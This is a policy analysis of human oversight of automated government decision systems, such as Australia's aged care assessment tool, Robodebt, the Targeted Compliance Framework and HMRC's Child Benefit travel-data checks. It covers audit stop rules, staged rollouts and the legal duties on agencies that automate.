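Australian aged care assessors expected to be able to overrule their software, but learned the day before it went live that they could not. Since 1 November 2025, assessors have entered details of an older person's health and circumstances into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An algorithm uses these details to assign one of eight levels of funding for ongoing help at home, and another sets the person's priority. The government says the funding algorithm follows published rules and is not AI, according to the aged care news site HelloCare (2025).

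Guidance from May 2025 said assessors could accept or adjust the result. But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate committee heard the decision to remove this power was made in the lead-up to the 2024-25 budget. The change appeared in a new manual on 31 October 2025. Internal papers in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show that assessors could still override the tool to recommend short-term help, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a care home. They could not move someone from one level of ongoing home support to the next.

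The department's main defence is consistency. Two people with the same needs should get the same help, but assessors working for different organisations may judge them differently. Money is limited, so a generous assessor in one town could leave less for people elsewhere. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department has also attributed wrong results to the answers assessors enter. HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026) quotes the aged care minister, Sam Rae, telling Parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input". Assessors do still supply the information, but critics were asking who could change the result.

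Officials also pointed to the 22,000 assessments behind the algorithm. But the consultancy Taylor Fry, which had reviewed that trial data for the department, said it was prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. Its review did not cover whether the system worked well enough to do without a human decision-maker. Assessors had used some of the clinical questionnaires, including the one for depression, in fewer than 3% of the trial assessments, probably because few people met the criteria for them. Data with so few cases of a need gives an algorithm little basis for assessing it.

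Critics also objected on technical grounds. An article in Aged Care Insite argued that the tool combines 11 clinical instruments whose error rates compound. Some of those errors may cancel out, so the article's stronger point is that no study shows how well the combined result predicts the care people need. HelloCare (2026) reported that Lynda Henderson, a member of the working group that helped design the tool, called the version that went live a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions.

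An older person who disagrees with a decision has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports 989 requests since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous financial year. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 requests. It confirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 requests had no legal standing. The published categories do not account for the remaining 65. The department changed 59% of the 224 decisions that it either confirmed or changed. People who ask for a review are not a random sample, so this figure does not estimate the tool's overall error rate.

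Kate Chaney, an independent MP, wrote in The New Daily's *We said 'never again' after Robodebt* that a reviewer, even at the Administrative Review Tribunal, can only order another assessment, after which the program decides again. This falls short of full merits review. Chaney wrote that the agency running the National Disability Insurance Scheme was planning a similar system for disabled people's support packages, also without a human override. *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (Chaney, 2026) proposes a law requiring risk assessments, human accountability for high-risk decisions and independent oversight.

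### What has changed since the launch

In June 2026 the government created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool's assessments had repeatedly understated how urgent their needs were. It later added an escalation route for complex cases and, in August, a function that lets assessors reopen and amend an assessment. The algorithm still determines the funding, and The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that experts in the sector were unimpressed.

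Editing the answers works well when an assessor has made an entry error. But when the answers are right and the result is wrong, editing them tempts the assessor to exaggerate a person's frailty until the program gives a suitable level. The file then contains false information, and the department cannot tell that anyone disagreed with the algorithm. If assessors could openly override the result and give written reasons, the department would have a list of cases in which the rules may be wrong.

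A bill from opposition senator Anne Ruston would let assessors change the result and give people assessed since the launch a right to reassessment. HelloCare (2026) reported the bill's introduction in June. According to the petition, the Senate has since passed the bill, but the government is blocking it in the lower house.

According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The investigation did not test whether the system's results were clinically correct. It recommended a law allowing officials to replace a result with their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional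 circumstances in January 2027, and has commissioned an independent review to report in the first half of that year.

### Automation bias

Restoring staff's power to override the system would help only if they used it, and automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, may discourage them. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) pooled studies of clinicians using computer advice and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

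The evidence from experiments in public administration is less clear. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants had to decide about teachers' jobs using a performance score and other information that conflicted with it. Some learned that the score came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any experiment.

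In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whatever its source. This effect did not appear in the third experiment, which used civil servants, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had recently made them alert to discrimination. These results suggest that officials do not put special trust in machines, but they do not show that officials check advice carefully. Survey participants also have more time to think than employees with a heavy caseload.

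In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a hotline in the United States where a program scored reports of possible child abuse. A technical fault had made it display some wrong scores. Child welfare workers were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They also had other information, including what the caller had told them.

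From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. Jędrzej Niklas, who researched the system, attributed the low rate to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the software was objective.

### What makes a review real

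The hotline staff had their own evidence, while the Polish staff had little time and some reason to fear disagreeing. An agency can change all of these conditions.

An agency should set caseloads by timing how long a careful check takes. A reviewer with 200 files a day has less than two and a half minutes for each and will mostly just sign them. The screen should show which facts produced the result and how, so that the reviewer of Rosa's case sees "one-way booking, no return found" instead of "high risk".

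The reviewer also needs evidence the program did not use. Rereading Rosa's travel record would add nothing, but a call to her employer would show that she was at work that week. Staff must have the authority to make that call and to rely on the answer.

Staff must also be able to disagree with the system safely. In Australia, the health department told assessment organisations that it would monitor overrides as part of managing their contracts, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach". Those contracts are worth $1.5 billion over five years, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. An organisation that depends on such a contract has a reason to discourage its assessors from disagreeing. A department can reasonably look for unusual patterns of overrides, but it should also question staff who never override anything.

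An agency cannot tell whether reviewers are paying attention by counting how often they override the program, because overrides will be rare if the program is accurate or if the reviewers are careless. It can test the reviewers by adding invented cases with known errors to their work. If they catch only 10 of 50 planted errors, they are missing most of the real ones too, provided that the planted errors are about as hard to spot.

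### Pausing recovery while a debt is in dispute

In recommendation 18.1, the Royal Commission called for a Services Australia debt policy under which staff do not start or continue recovery while a debt is under review or in dispute, unless a law expressly allows it. Staff would also have to consider each person's circumstances first, respond proportionately to hardship and give people ample opportunity to challenge a debt before referring it for recovery. The exception for recovery allowed by law is a weakness, since an agency whose law already permits deductions during a dispute could keep making them.

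Governments have reasons to resist a general pause. While deductions are paused, a person may run up a larger debt, hide money or leave the country. If disputing a debt stops the deductions, some people who know they owe the money will dispute it anyway, and the agency will collect less or collect later.

How serious these objections are depends on what the agency pauses. Suppose Rosa's disputed debt is £1,200 and the agency deducts £60 a month. A three-month pause without interest leaves the debt unchanged and costs the government about £12 if it borrows at 4% a year. Without the pause, the agency would take £180 from Rosa before anyone found that she owed nothing.

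Restoring a stopped benefit carries more risk. If the agency pays Rosa £900 a month for three months and she turns out to be ineligible, she will owe another £2,700. The employee should consider the evidence and how she would live without the money, and could restore part of the payment. But stopping the money can also be risky, as when HMRC's Child Benefit exercise stopped payments to many eligible families.

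A time limit deals with most disputes raised only to delay repayment, provided that it binds the agency. If a pause expires after eight weeks whether or not anyone has reviewed the debt, the agency gains by being slow. The pause should last until the agency gives a reasoned decision, with deadlines for that decision and for the citizen's evidence. Charging no interest during the pause lets people with honest doubts dispute a debt without owing more if they are wrong.

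In cases of suspected fraud, a senior official could refuse a pause if there is specific evidence, such as signs that the person is moving money abroad. An automated fraud flag should not be enough, since most of MiDAS's fraud findings were false. The agency also should not add a penalty before an employee has examined whether the person meant to deceive it.

People in distress are unlikely to know that they must ask for a pause. The pause should start as soon as someone tells the agency by phone, letter or chatbot that a debt is wrong, without their having to fill in a separate form. Staff should also be able to start one when a caller is too upset to discuss the debt.

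## Monitoring for mass error and stopping a faulty system

An employee who pauses Rosa's debt protects only Rosa. If the travel match treats every booking as a journey, it will keep raising false debts against other people, most of whom will never reach an employee who can intervene. The agency needs to notice when many of its decisions are wrong and have a rule for when to stop making them.

### Random audits and a stop rule

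The most dependable check is to have experienced staff redo a random sample of decisions from scratch every week. Because the sample is random, it includes people who never complained or appealed. These staff, like those who review a single case, need evidence that the program did not use.

Suppose an agency makes 20,000 automated decisions a week, about the pace of Robodebt's letters, and audits 200 of them. It expects about 2% to be wrong even when the system is working normally. Under its stop rule, it must pause the process if it finds 10 or more errors in the week's sample.

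If *p* is the true error rate, the chance of finding exactly *k* errors is C(200, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* decisions from 200. Adding up the chances for 10 errors and above gives the chance of a halt:

| True error rate | Expected errors in the sample | Chance of a halt in the first week | Wrong decisions each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 0.7% | 400 |
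| 5% | 10 | 55% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 20 | 99.6% | 2,000 |

At an error rate of 10%, the rule will almost certainly stop the process in the first week, and each week of delay after that would add 2,000 wrong decisions. At 5%, the rule may take longer, but it has a 96% chance of stopping the process within four weeks.

A 0.7% chance of a false halt each week adds up to about a one-in-three chance of at least one over a year. The agency can keep false halts short by auditing another 200 decisions within a few days and restarting the system if the second sample looks normal. If each audit takes half an hour, auditing 200 decisions a week will occupy four staff who each have 25 hours a week for casework.

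The rule is poor at detecting faults that affect a small group. If a program gets every decision wrong for 1% of claimants, it adds about two errors to the sample, and the chance of a halt in any week is about 8%. The agency should therefore take extra samples from groups with unusual circumstances, such as people who live near a border or have several employers. It should also define what counts as an error before the audits begin and keep the auditors independent of the program's managers, who might otherwise reclassify the tenth error to avoid a halt.

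### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

Audits work only if the auditors know what the law requires. In Australia, two agencies unlawfully cancelled payments for more than a year without realising that the law had changed what they had to consider.

The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, penalises jobseekers who miss appointments, job searches or other required tasks. Private employment providers record demerits against people they think had no valid reason. After five demerits and two reviews, a jobseeker can enter the "penalty zone". A third failure there led to cancellation, and the person lost four weeks of payments and had to apply again.

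Until April 2022, the law required the government to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone in the penalty zone who had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether a penalty was the right response, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. The software was not changed. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), it cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, and officials did not consider whether a penalty was appropriate either.

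The second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), counts 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. Of those people, 46% were First Nations, compared with 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had at least one vulnerability indicator, such as mental illness or homelessness.

The fault began with a misunderstanding inside the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which set the policy. Its policy staff wanted the amendment to support existing practice. They thought the department's lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the amendment would do. Services Australia, which decided the penalties, asked about the removal of "must" in April 2021 and said it was "critically important" to meet. The department replied that it did not expect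 processes to change, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia had pursued the question.

Both agencies had quality checks. The department tested whether the software followed its business rules, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had tested it against the legislation. Services Australia looked for decisions that the law did not support, but its staff believed the law supported the cancellations, so they would probably have passed them in a random audit too. A general sample would also have contained very few cancellations, because there were only about eight a week.

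Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice about it. It received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. If the cancellations came at an even pace, about 350 of the 985 happened in those ten months. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped in September 2023, but concluded that the draft advice gave the department enough reason to act well before July.

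The department had been slow to repair earlier faults too. In April 2020 its IT staff found an error that kept people in the penalty zone for too long. That error and a later one affected 1,165 people, and the department did not release fixes until August and September 2023. The fixes caused a third error, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. An agency should audit a repaired system as closely as a new one.

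### Pausing and restarting the penalties

The July 2024 order stopped only cancellations for repeated failures. In September 2024 the department paused cancellations for failing to reconnect with employment services. It paused two more kinds of penalty in March 2025 and penalties for refusing work in July 2025. The system automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments after the department had decided to pause cancellations. In February 2025 Services Australia was still sending letters warning of a cancellation that could no longer happen. When an agency halts a system, it needs a list of everything that must stop, including letters, and someone has to check that each item has stopped.

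Temporary payment suspensions continued. ACOSS, a council of Australian welfare organisations, said in August 2025 that they still affected hundreds of thousands of people each quarter. The program suspended payments to jobseekers in the penalty zone as soon as a provider reported a failure, but gave other jobseekers five working days to respond first.

By 1 December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,964, or about A$1,445 each. The department recommended compensation only for people who would have kept their payments if an official had considered their circumstances properly. Others had to supply more information, and anyone with further losses had to make a separate claim. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this unfair because people had to find records up to three years old to correct the agencies' mistake.

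The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations says it restarted two kinds of penalty on 26 October 2026. It can again cancel payments to people who do not reconnect within four weeks and suspend payments to people who refuse suitable work. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's head, Duggan (2026), had made the restart conditional on software tests and better guidance for staff. Penalties for repeated failures remain paused until the department has built human decisions into the process, which it expects to do in early 2027. The 2022 law also required digital protections for jobseekers, but these were still only a draft in October 2026.

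### Appeals and complaints

The overturn rate, the share of reviewed decisions that change in the citizen's favour, is easy to collect but usually covers only people who ask for a review, and few benefit disputes reach a tribunal. Suppose 2,000 of 20,000 decisions are wrong, 40 people appeal and 30 win. The overturn rate is 75%, far above the true error rate of 10%, but the appeals have corrected only 30 of the 2,000 errors. If a harder appeal form later cuts appeals to four, managers may think the fault has gone away.

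Services Australia had better data than this because it investigated alleged failures in the penalty zone without waiting for an appeal. Between April 2022 and July 2024 it investigated 18,170 and rejected 27% after talking to the jobseeker. The two most common reasons were a medical condition and confusion about the requirement. The employment department's desk reviews, which covered other stages of the process, removed 17% to 19% of recorded failures. The two sets of cases differ, but talking to the jobseeker can reveal facts missing from the file.

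The department seems to have made little use of these figures. The Ombudsman could not tell how the department used the overturn rates to supervise providers. In its published performance ratings, the department rated providers "moderate" on measures for which it had too little data. It also told the Ombudsman that it had an app to flag sudden rises in demerits, then admitted that the app was unfinished. A monitoring system should show missing data as missing, because readers could take a moderate rating to mean that someone had assessed the provider's performance.

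Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to audit, especially when several people describe the same letter or the same wrong figure. But Services Australia turned away complaints about employment providers with a letter that told people to contact "the relevant agency" without naming it. Services Australia and the department received 11,652 complaints about employment services in two years, and the department could not say how many challenged a provider's decision or what their outcomes were. It began recording outcomes in March 2025.

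A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system is working properly. HMRC noted that complaints about Child Benefit did not rise in autumn 2025, while it was suspending payments to thousands of eligible families. A parent whose money has stopped will probably ring first and may never make a formal complaint. HMRC also pointed to the small amount of compensation it had paid, £3,200 to 51 people by April 2026. But it offered compensation only to claimants who could show a financial loss or distress, so the total is a poor measure of how many people the suspensions harmed.

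### Staff warnings and silence

Employees often see a fault before managers do, as Colleen Taylor did with Robodebt. But each employee sees only part of the process, and a whole team can share a mistaken belief, as the Australian policy staff did. An agency should group warnings by the rule, dataset or letter they concern, so that it can recognise reports from three offices as one problem. A lack of warnings may mean only that staff have stopped expecting a reply.

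An agency's figures can also be misleading when claimants do not reply. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC, the tax authority, ended payments to claimants who did not answer its letters, so the 61% of enquiries it classed as ineligible may include some eligible people. HMRC saw the high rate as support for suspending payments immediately, but that rate may have made the case look stronger than it was.

Australian officials also drew reassurance from people who did not respond. The Commonwealth Ombudsman noted concerns about cancellations for failing to reconnect, citing a Guardian report that more than 300,000 people were affected. The head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replied in the *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* that a large majority of people who did not reconnect had reported being employed three months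 later, so many may have lost nothing. That is plausible for people who had found work, but the employment figure does not show how the others lived, or whether those with jobs had any income in the first few weeks. An agency can learn more by phoning or visiting a random sample of people who did not respond and counting those it cannot find as unknown.

### India's national complaints portal

Software can help find patterns in large numbers of complaints. India's Centralised Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS) is an online portal for complaints to central ministries and state governments. In September 2023 the department that runs it launched a new version of an AI monitoring tool, built with the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur. The tool sorts and analyses complaints by subject, ministry and place to help officials find the root causes. For example, if 500 pensioners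 in one district report a missing payment in the same week, officials can look for a shared cause, such as a failed bank file, instead of answering each complaint separately.

Under guidelines issued in August 2024, ministries should resolve complaints within 21 days and analyse their causes. But an official can close a complaint by sending a standard reply or explaining that another office is responsible. If 1,000 people complain about the same fault and each gets a reply in ten days, the portal will record 1,000 fast closures even if nobody has fixed the fault.

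The number of complaints closed and the average time to close them are not evidence that anyone solved the problems. A call centre rings people after closure to ask if they are satisfied, and dissatisfied people can appeal. Their answers are better evidence, but they leave out people who do not pick up, and someone may be dissatisfied with a correct refusal. To measure resolution directly, auditors would have to check a random sample of closed complaints to see whether, for example, the pension arrived or the record changed. They should also check whether new complaints about the same cause fell after officials said they had fixed it.

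### How HMRC noticed the Child Benefit error

A rise in phone calls alerted HMRC that its 2025 travel-data checks had gone wrong. The National Audit Office published weekly figures:

| Week starting | New enquiries | Calls handled |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September | 1,438 | 132 |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 1,131 |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 2,156 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 2,798 |
| 27 October | 743 | 3,205 |

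HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, so the number of calls alone did not show that anything was wrong. The number of calls per 100 open enquiries was a better sign, and it rose from eight to 13 in the week starting 29 September. But it was not a clear-cut one, because it had briefly reached ten in August, when there were few cases. HMRC realised around the middle of October that it had to act, but it opened more enquiries in the week starting 20 October than in any other, and only stopped opening them at the end of the month.

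If HMRC had paused after the week starting 29 September, about 14,000 more families would have kept their payments. If these families were typical of the whole group, more than 8,000 of them were eligible. The right week is easy to choose in hindsight, so an agency should set the threshold for pausing before it sends the letters. It should also count unanswered calls, since jammed phone lines can hide a surge in callers.

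HMRC then trained its new staff to do a simpler version of the payroll check so it could restore payments in bulk. It also apologised and gave claimants four more weeks to send evidence. It had completed enquiries for 76% of the claims it confirmed as eligible by mid-November, and for 93% by the end of December. It could not say how long families had waited on average.

The first public figures were misleading because most of the difficult cases were still open. In The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* (2025), HMRC said the problem affected "a very small number" of claimants. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* later reported almost 15,000 legitimate claimants, four times the number admitted earlier, and only 1,019 ineligible ones. The ineligible count had risen to 9,010 by April 2026 because these claims generally took longer to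 confirm. An agency that publishes early results should say how many cases are still open.

HMRC says it did not use automated decision-making, since its staff suspended the payments and judged the evidence. Having an official involved in each case did not prevent a mass error, because the officials all followed the same flawed process.

### Staged release and volume caps

In a staged release, an agency starts with a few cases, checks the results and expands only if they are good enough. Starting small doesn't protect people if the agency expands before it has the results. HMRC started slowly, opening about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, but nearly 90% of them were still open in the seventh week, just before it sped up. HMRC also had no forum responsible for approving the move from the pilot to full operation.

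A successful pilot is also of little use if the agency then changes the process. At a workshop in May 2025, HMRC's operational staff agreed to move the payroll check and lengthen the form. The government board that approved the wider use of travel data did not know about these changes, and the rules did not require HMRC to report changes made after the pilot. The board has since introduced an annual check. A stronger rule would require the agency to return a process to its first stage whenever it changes the data, the staff or the letters.

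HMRC restarted enquiries in March 2026 with a cap of 50 new cases a week, and raised the cap to 100 in late April. A separate team checked every case, and staff rang claimants to see whether they understood the letters. Claimants now have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends their payments. HMRC also restored the early payroll check, added ferry and rail data, and removed Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland.

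The effect of a cap is easy to calculate. The number of wrong decisions before a halt is the weekly volume, multiplied by the error rate and by the number of weeks the agency takes to notice. Suppose that 59% of enquiries concern eligible families and the agency takes eight weeks to notice:

- At 50 enquiries a week, it troubles 50 × 59% × 8 = 236 eligible families.
- At 5,240 a week, HMRC's peak, it troubles 5,240 × 59% × 8, or about 24,700.

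Small rollout stages can miss rare faults. A fault that affects one case in 1,000 has about a one-in-three chance of appearing in the first 400 cases. The agency should therefore deliberately test difficult cases before launch, such as a cancelled flight, a return by ferry and a child born after the parent's trip. The software should enforce the 50-case cap by refusing to open any more cases, because a busy manager may overlook a limit that exists only in a memo.

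### Who can stop the system

HMRC's internal auditors found that no single senior official was in charge of the travel-data checks. At Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the head of the department has that role, and the department says he will stop decisions if he has reasonable concerns about their lawfulness. But a department head may hear about a fault late. An agency should also name an official closer to the work, with a deputy for weekends, who can halt the process without asking the finance team or a minister.

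Once the audit reaches the threshold, the process should stop unless a more senior person gives written reasons for continuing. Without this rule, an official who wants to stop the process has to prove the system is faulty, and the agency may spend months waiting for final legal advice.

The agency must also decide in advance what a halt will stop. It is safer to stop new debts, deductions, penalties and suspensions while continuing benefits at the last amount staff consider reliable, because switching off a program that pays benefits would leave recipients without money. The agency then has to find the people the fault has already harmed, correct their cases without making them apply, and warn the staff who answer the phones.

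Savings targets make it harder to stop a faulty system. HMRC initially assumed that the travel-data checks would save £128 million in the first year, or about £2.5 million a week. A manager who stops the checks can see the lost savings at once. HMRC measured the losses it had prevented but had no direct targets for how it treated claimants, so wrongly stopping a family's payment did not count against the program in the same way.

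Halting a system costs money because some people will keep receiving payments they are not entitled to. But HMRC could afford to halt its Child Benefit checks. It expected the checks, mainly those using travel data, to save £14 for every £1 spent, while the government usually asks for at least £3. HMRC could have lost more than three-quarters of the expected savings and still met that standard. It opened almost no new enquiries for four months and still expects the savings over five years to be broadly unchanged, though it had not recalculated them when the National Audit Office reported in June 2026.

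Agencies could reduce the pressure by counting a saving only after the time for appeals has passed. They should subtract from the total any money withheld from eligible people and the cost of correcting mistakes. The budget should also allow for several weeks of halts a year, so that managers don't miss targets by following the stop rule.

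## Legal duties on agencies that automate

A manager with a savings target can ignore a stop rule that exists only in internal policy. A legal duty is harder to ignore, but many legal protections against automated decisions take effect only when a citizen invokes them. A person in crisis may not know that a right exists, or may be too distressed to write the letter it requires, so the agency has to protect that person without being asked.

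Most of the law concerns decisions, such as whether someone owes money. Many of the rules therefore don't apply to bots that only handle contact with citizens, even when a bot hangs up on a caller.

### The duties compared

The table shows the main duties as of December 2026. The American column covers federal agencies only.

| Duty | EU and Netherlands | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | Does it work unasked? |
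|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | National law must allow fully automated decisions | No general rule on automation | A 1998 act lets computers make benefit decisions | Legislation must expressly allow it | Yes, if the agency checks every rule in the program |
| Notice | For fully automated decisions and chatbots; for high-risk AI from December 2027 | A public list of AI systems | For significant automated decisions, plus public algorithm records | In privacy policies from 10 December 2026 | Only if it arrives with the decision |
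| Reasons | With Dutch decisions; the logic of the software on request | With unfavourable Social Security decisions | For benefit decisions, sometimes only on request | Often only on request | Only if the letter contains them |
| Human contact | No general right; Dutch reform delayed | No general right | No general right | No general right | No duty to test |
| Human review | Usually on request | Through appeals, "when appropriate" | On request | On request, then at a tribunal | Rarely |
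| Impact assessment | Data protection now; fundamental rights from December 2027 | For high-impact AI, with waivers | Data protection and equality | Privacy, for high-risk projects | Yes, if it considers people in crisis |
| Crisis handling | No specific duty | No federal duty; some state laws on companion chatbots | No specific duty | No specific duty | Hardly any duty to test |

### Legal authority

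In Australia, a computer may make an administrative decision only if legislation expressly allows it, according to the *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills. The legislation must also make someone, usually a minister or senior official, responsible for the result. The guidance recommends care with questions of judgement, such as whether a person has made reasonable efforts, because software may apply fixed criteria where an official should consider the individual case.

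Since 2001, a section of Australia's social security law, cited by the country's privacy and information regulator (OAIC), has let computer programs make any decision an officer could make. The section was in force throughout the Robodebt scheme. It allowed a computer to raise debts but did not make income averaging a lawful way to calculate them.

Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Dutch law allows fully automated decisions for public tasks unless they are based on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person.

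An agency must have legal authority before it launches an automated system, and this requirement can protect even people who have never heard of it. But the agency's lawyers have to check that the law allows the agency to use a program and that every rule in the program complies with the legislation. Australia's unlawful payment cancellations continued for more than two years because nobody had done these checks properly. The Australian government has proposed a general law on automated decisions.

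### Notice and reasons

Amendments to Australia's Privacy Act passed in 2024 impose a new disclosure duty from 10 December 2026. The duty covers programs that use personal information to make decisions that significantly affect people, or to do something substantially and directly related to making those decisions. The agency's privacy policy must list the kinds of information and decisions involved. The agency does not have to tell a person that a program produced their debt.

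In October 2025 the OAIC searched the websites of 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed in their official publication schemes that they did so, and nine others mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. None had published guidelines or policies on automated decisions. Some of the agencies that disclosed nothing may not be using their authority to automate.

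Australia's freedom of information law already contains a stronger protection. An agency may not disadvantage someone under an unpublished rule if they could lawfully have avoided the harm had they known the rule. A Robodebt recipient who confirmed an annual income total without knowing that software would average it might have relied on this protection, but only if they knew it existed.

British government policy requires central departments to publish records of algorithms that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public. *Conversational Platform*, DWP's record for its phone bot, reports that the department has completed data protection and equality assessments but gives none of their findings. Researchers can use such records to look for weaknesses, but hardly anyone who phones about a missing payment will have read one.

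EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation must explain in plain terms how it used a person's data to reach the decision, and that handing over a formula is not enough. Since August 2026, people must also be told when they are dealing with an AI chatbot, unless it is obvious, but this rule does not entitle them to speak to a member of staff.

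Notice helps someone in crisis only if it comes with the decision. If Rosa's debt letter had included the words "one-way booking, no return found", she could have explained on her first call that she never took the flight. Requiring agencies to print the reason and a staffed telephone number on every such letter would protect people who don't ask for them.

### Human review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. National law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. The GDPR covers simple arithmetic as well as machine learning, so it would have applied to a European version of Robodebt's automatic averaging.

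An agency can argue that a decision was not "solely" automated if an official signed it. The Court of Justice weakened this argument in a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning might apply where officials almost always follow a computer's recommendation. It applies less easily to the Dutch risk model, because that model selected claims for officials to review but did not decide them.

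Britain has replaced Article 22 with looser rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in force since February 2026. Agencies can now leave most significant decisions to software, with stricter limits if they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The safeguards apply if a decision had no "meaningful human involvement", and they should therefore cover decisions that an official signs without looking. They might not apply to a repeat of the Child Benefit exercise, in which HMRC staff suspended each payment themselves.

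Most people in the Robodebt pilots did not respond to the department, so a right to request a human reviewer would have done little to help them. Carney argues that Australia's reforms since Robodebt have restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but neglected systemic harm. The law could protect people who do not respond by requiring an official to check the evidence before the agency raises a debt or stops a payment. Australian officers did much of this checking before Robodebt.

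### The Dutch reform of administrative law

The Dutch government has been working on a bill to strengthen citizens' protection under the General Administrative Law Act, which governs how public bodies make decisions. The second childcare benefits inquiry called for reform of the act, including more personal contact. Parliament also asked for plain language and a right to make mistakes, according to a June 2026 debate in the Tweede Kamer.

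These changes would fill a gap in the current law. Dutch agencies normally have to hear a person before making an adverse decision based on information that someone else supplied about that person. They can skip this step for a financial decision if the person can object later and the agency can fully undo the harm. This exception relies on repayment undoing all the harm, which it does not do if a family has lost its home in the meantime.

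The proposed protections differ in how much citizens must do to benefit from them. Proportionality requires no action from citizens because it changes the decision itself. The hypothetical mother who could not prove part of her childcare costs would owe far less even if she never complained. A right to make mistakes also protects her without her asking if the agency has to offer her a chance to correct the error before it imposes a penalty. A right to personal contact helps her if an official must initiate the call, but much less if she has to request it.

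The bill has made slow progress. Van Baarle (2025) noted in *Motie van het lid Van Baarle* that the cabinet had not found the money for it. On 23 June 2026 the interior minister told Parliament in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Heerma, 2026) that the government would revise important parts of the bill and introduce the law in stages, to take more account of what agencies could manage. The letter gave no date. The concern about capacity is reasonable, since a right to speak to an official is of little use if no official is available.

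A separate bill on enforcing social security rules has moved faster. The Dutch lower house passed it on 2 July 2026, and the senate then took it up (Eerste Kamer, 2026). According to BILL's *Wet handhaving sociale zekerheid* (2026), the bill would give agencies more room to issue warnings, adapt their response to the person and decide not to recover money.

### The EU AI Act and public benefits

The AI Act, which the European Union (2024) adopted as a general law on artificial intelligence, classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An agency that uses such a system will have to:

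- give oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, including the ability to override the system
- assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, including who could be harmed and how the agency would respond
- tell people that the system is making or assisting a decision about them
- suspend the system if there is reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
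- explain the system's role in an adverse decision, if the person asks.

Agencies do not yet have to meet the high-risk rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, after delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. For high-risk systems in fields such as access to essential services, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The right to an explanation depends on the high-risk classification, so people will probably have to wait for that too. Some systems already in use have a further grace period.

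The Act does not treat software as AI if it only follows rules written by people. The Dutch risk model would probably be high-risk, but Robodebt's averaging, the all-or-nothing rule and the travel match that flagged Rosa would fall outside the Act.

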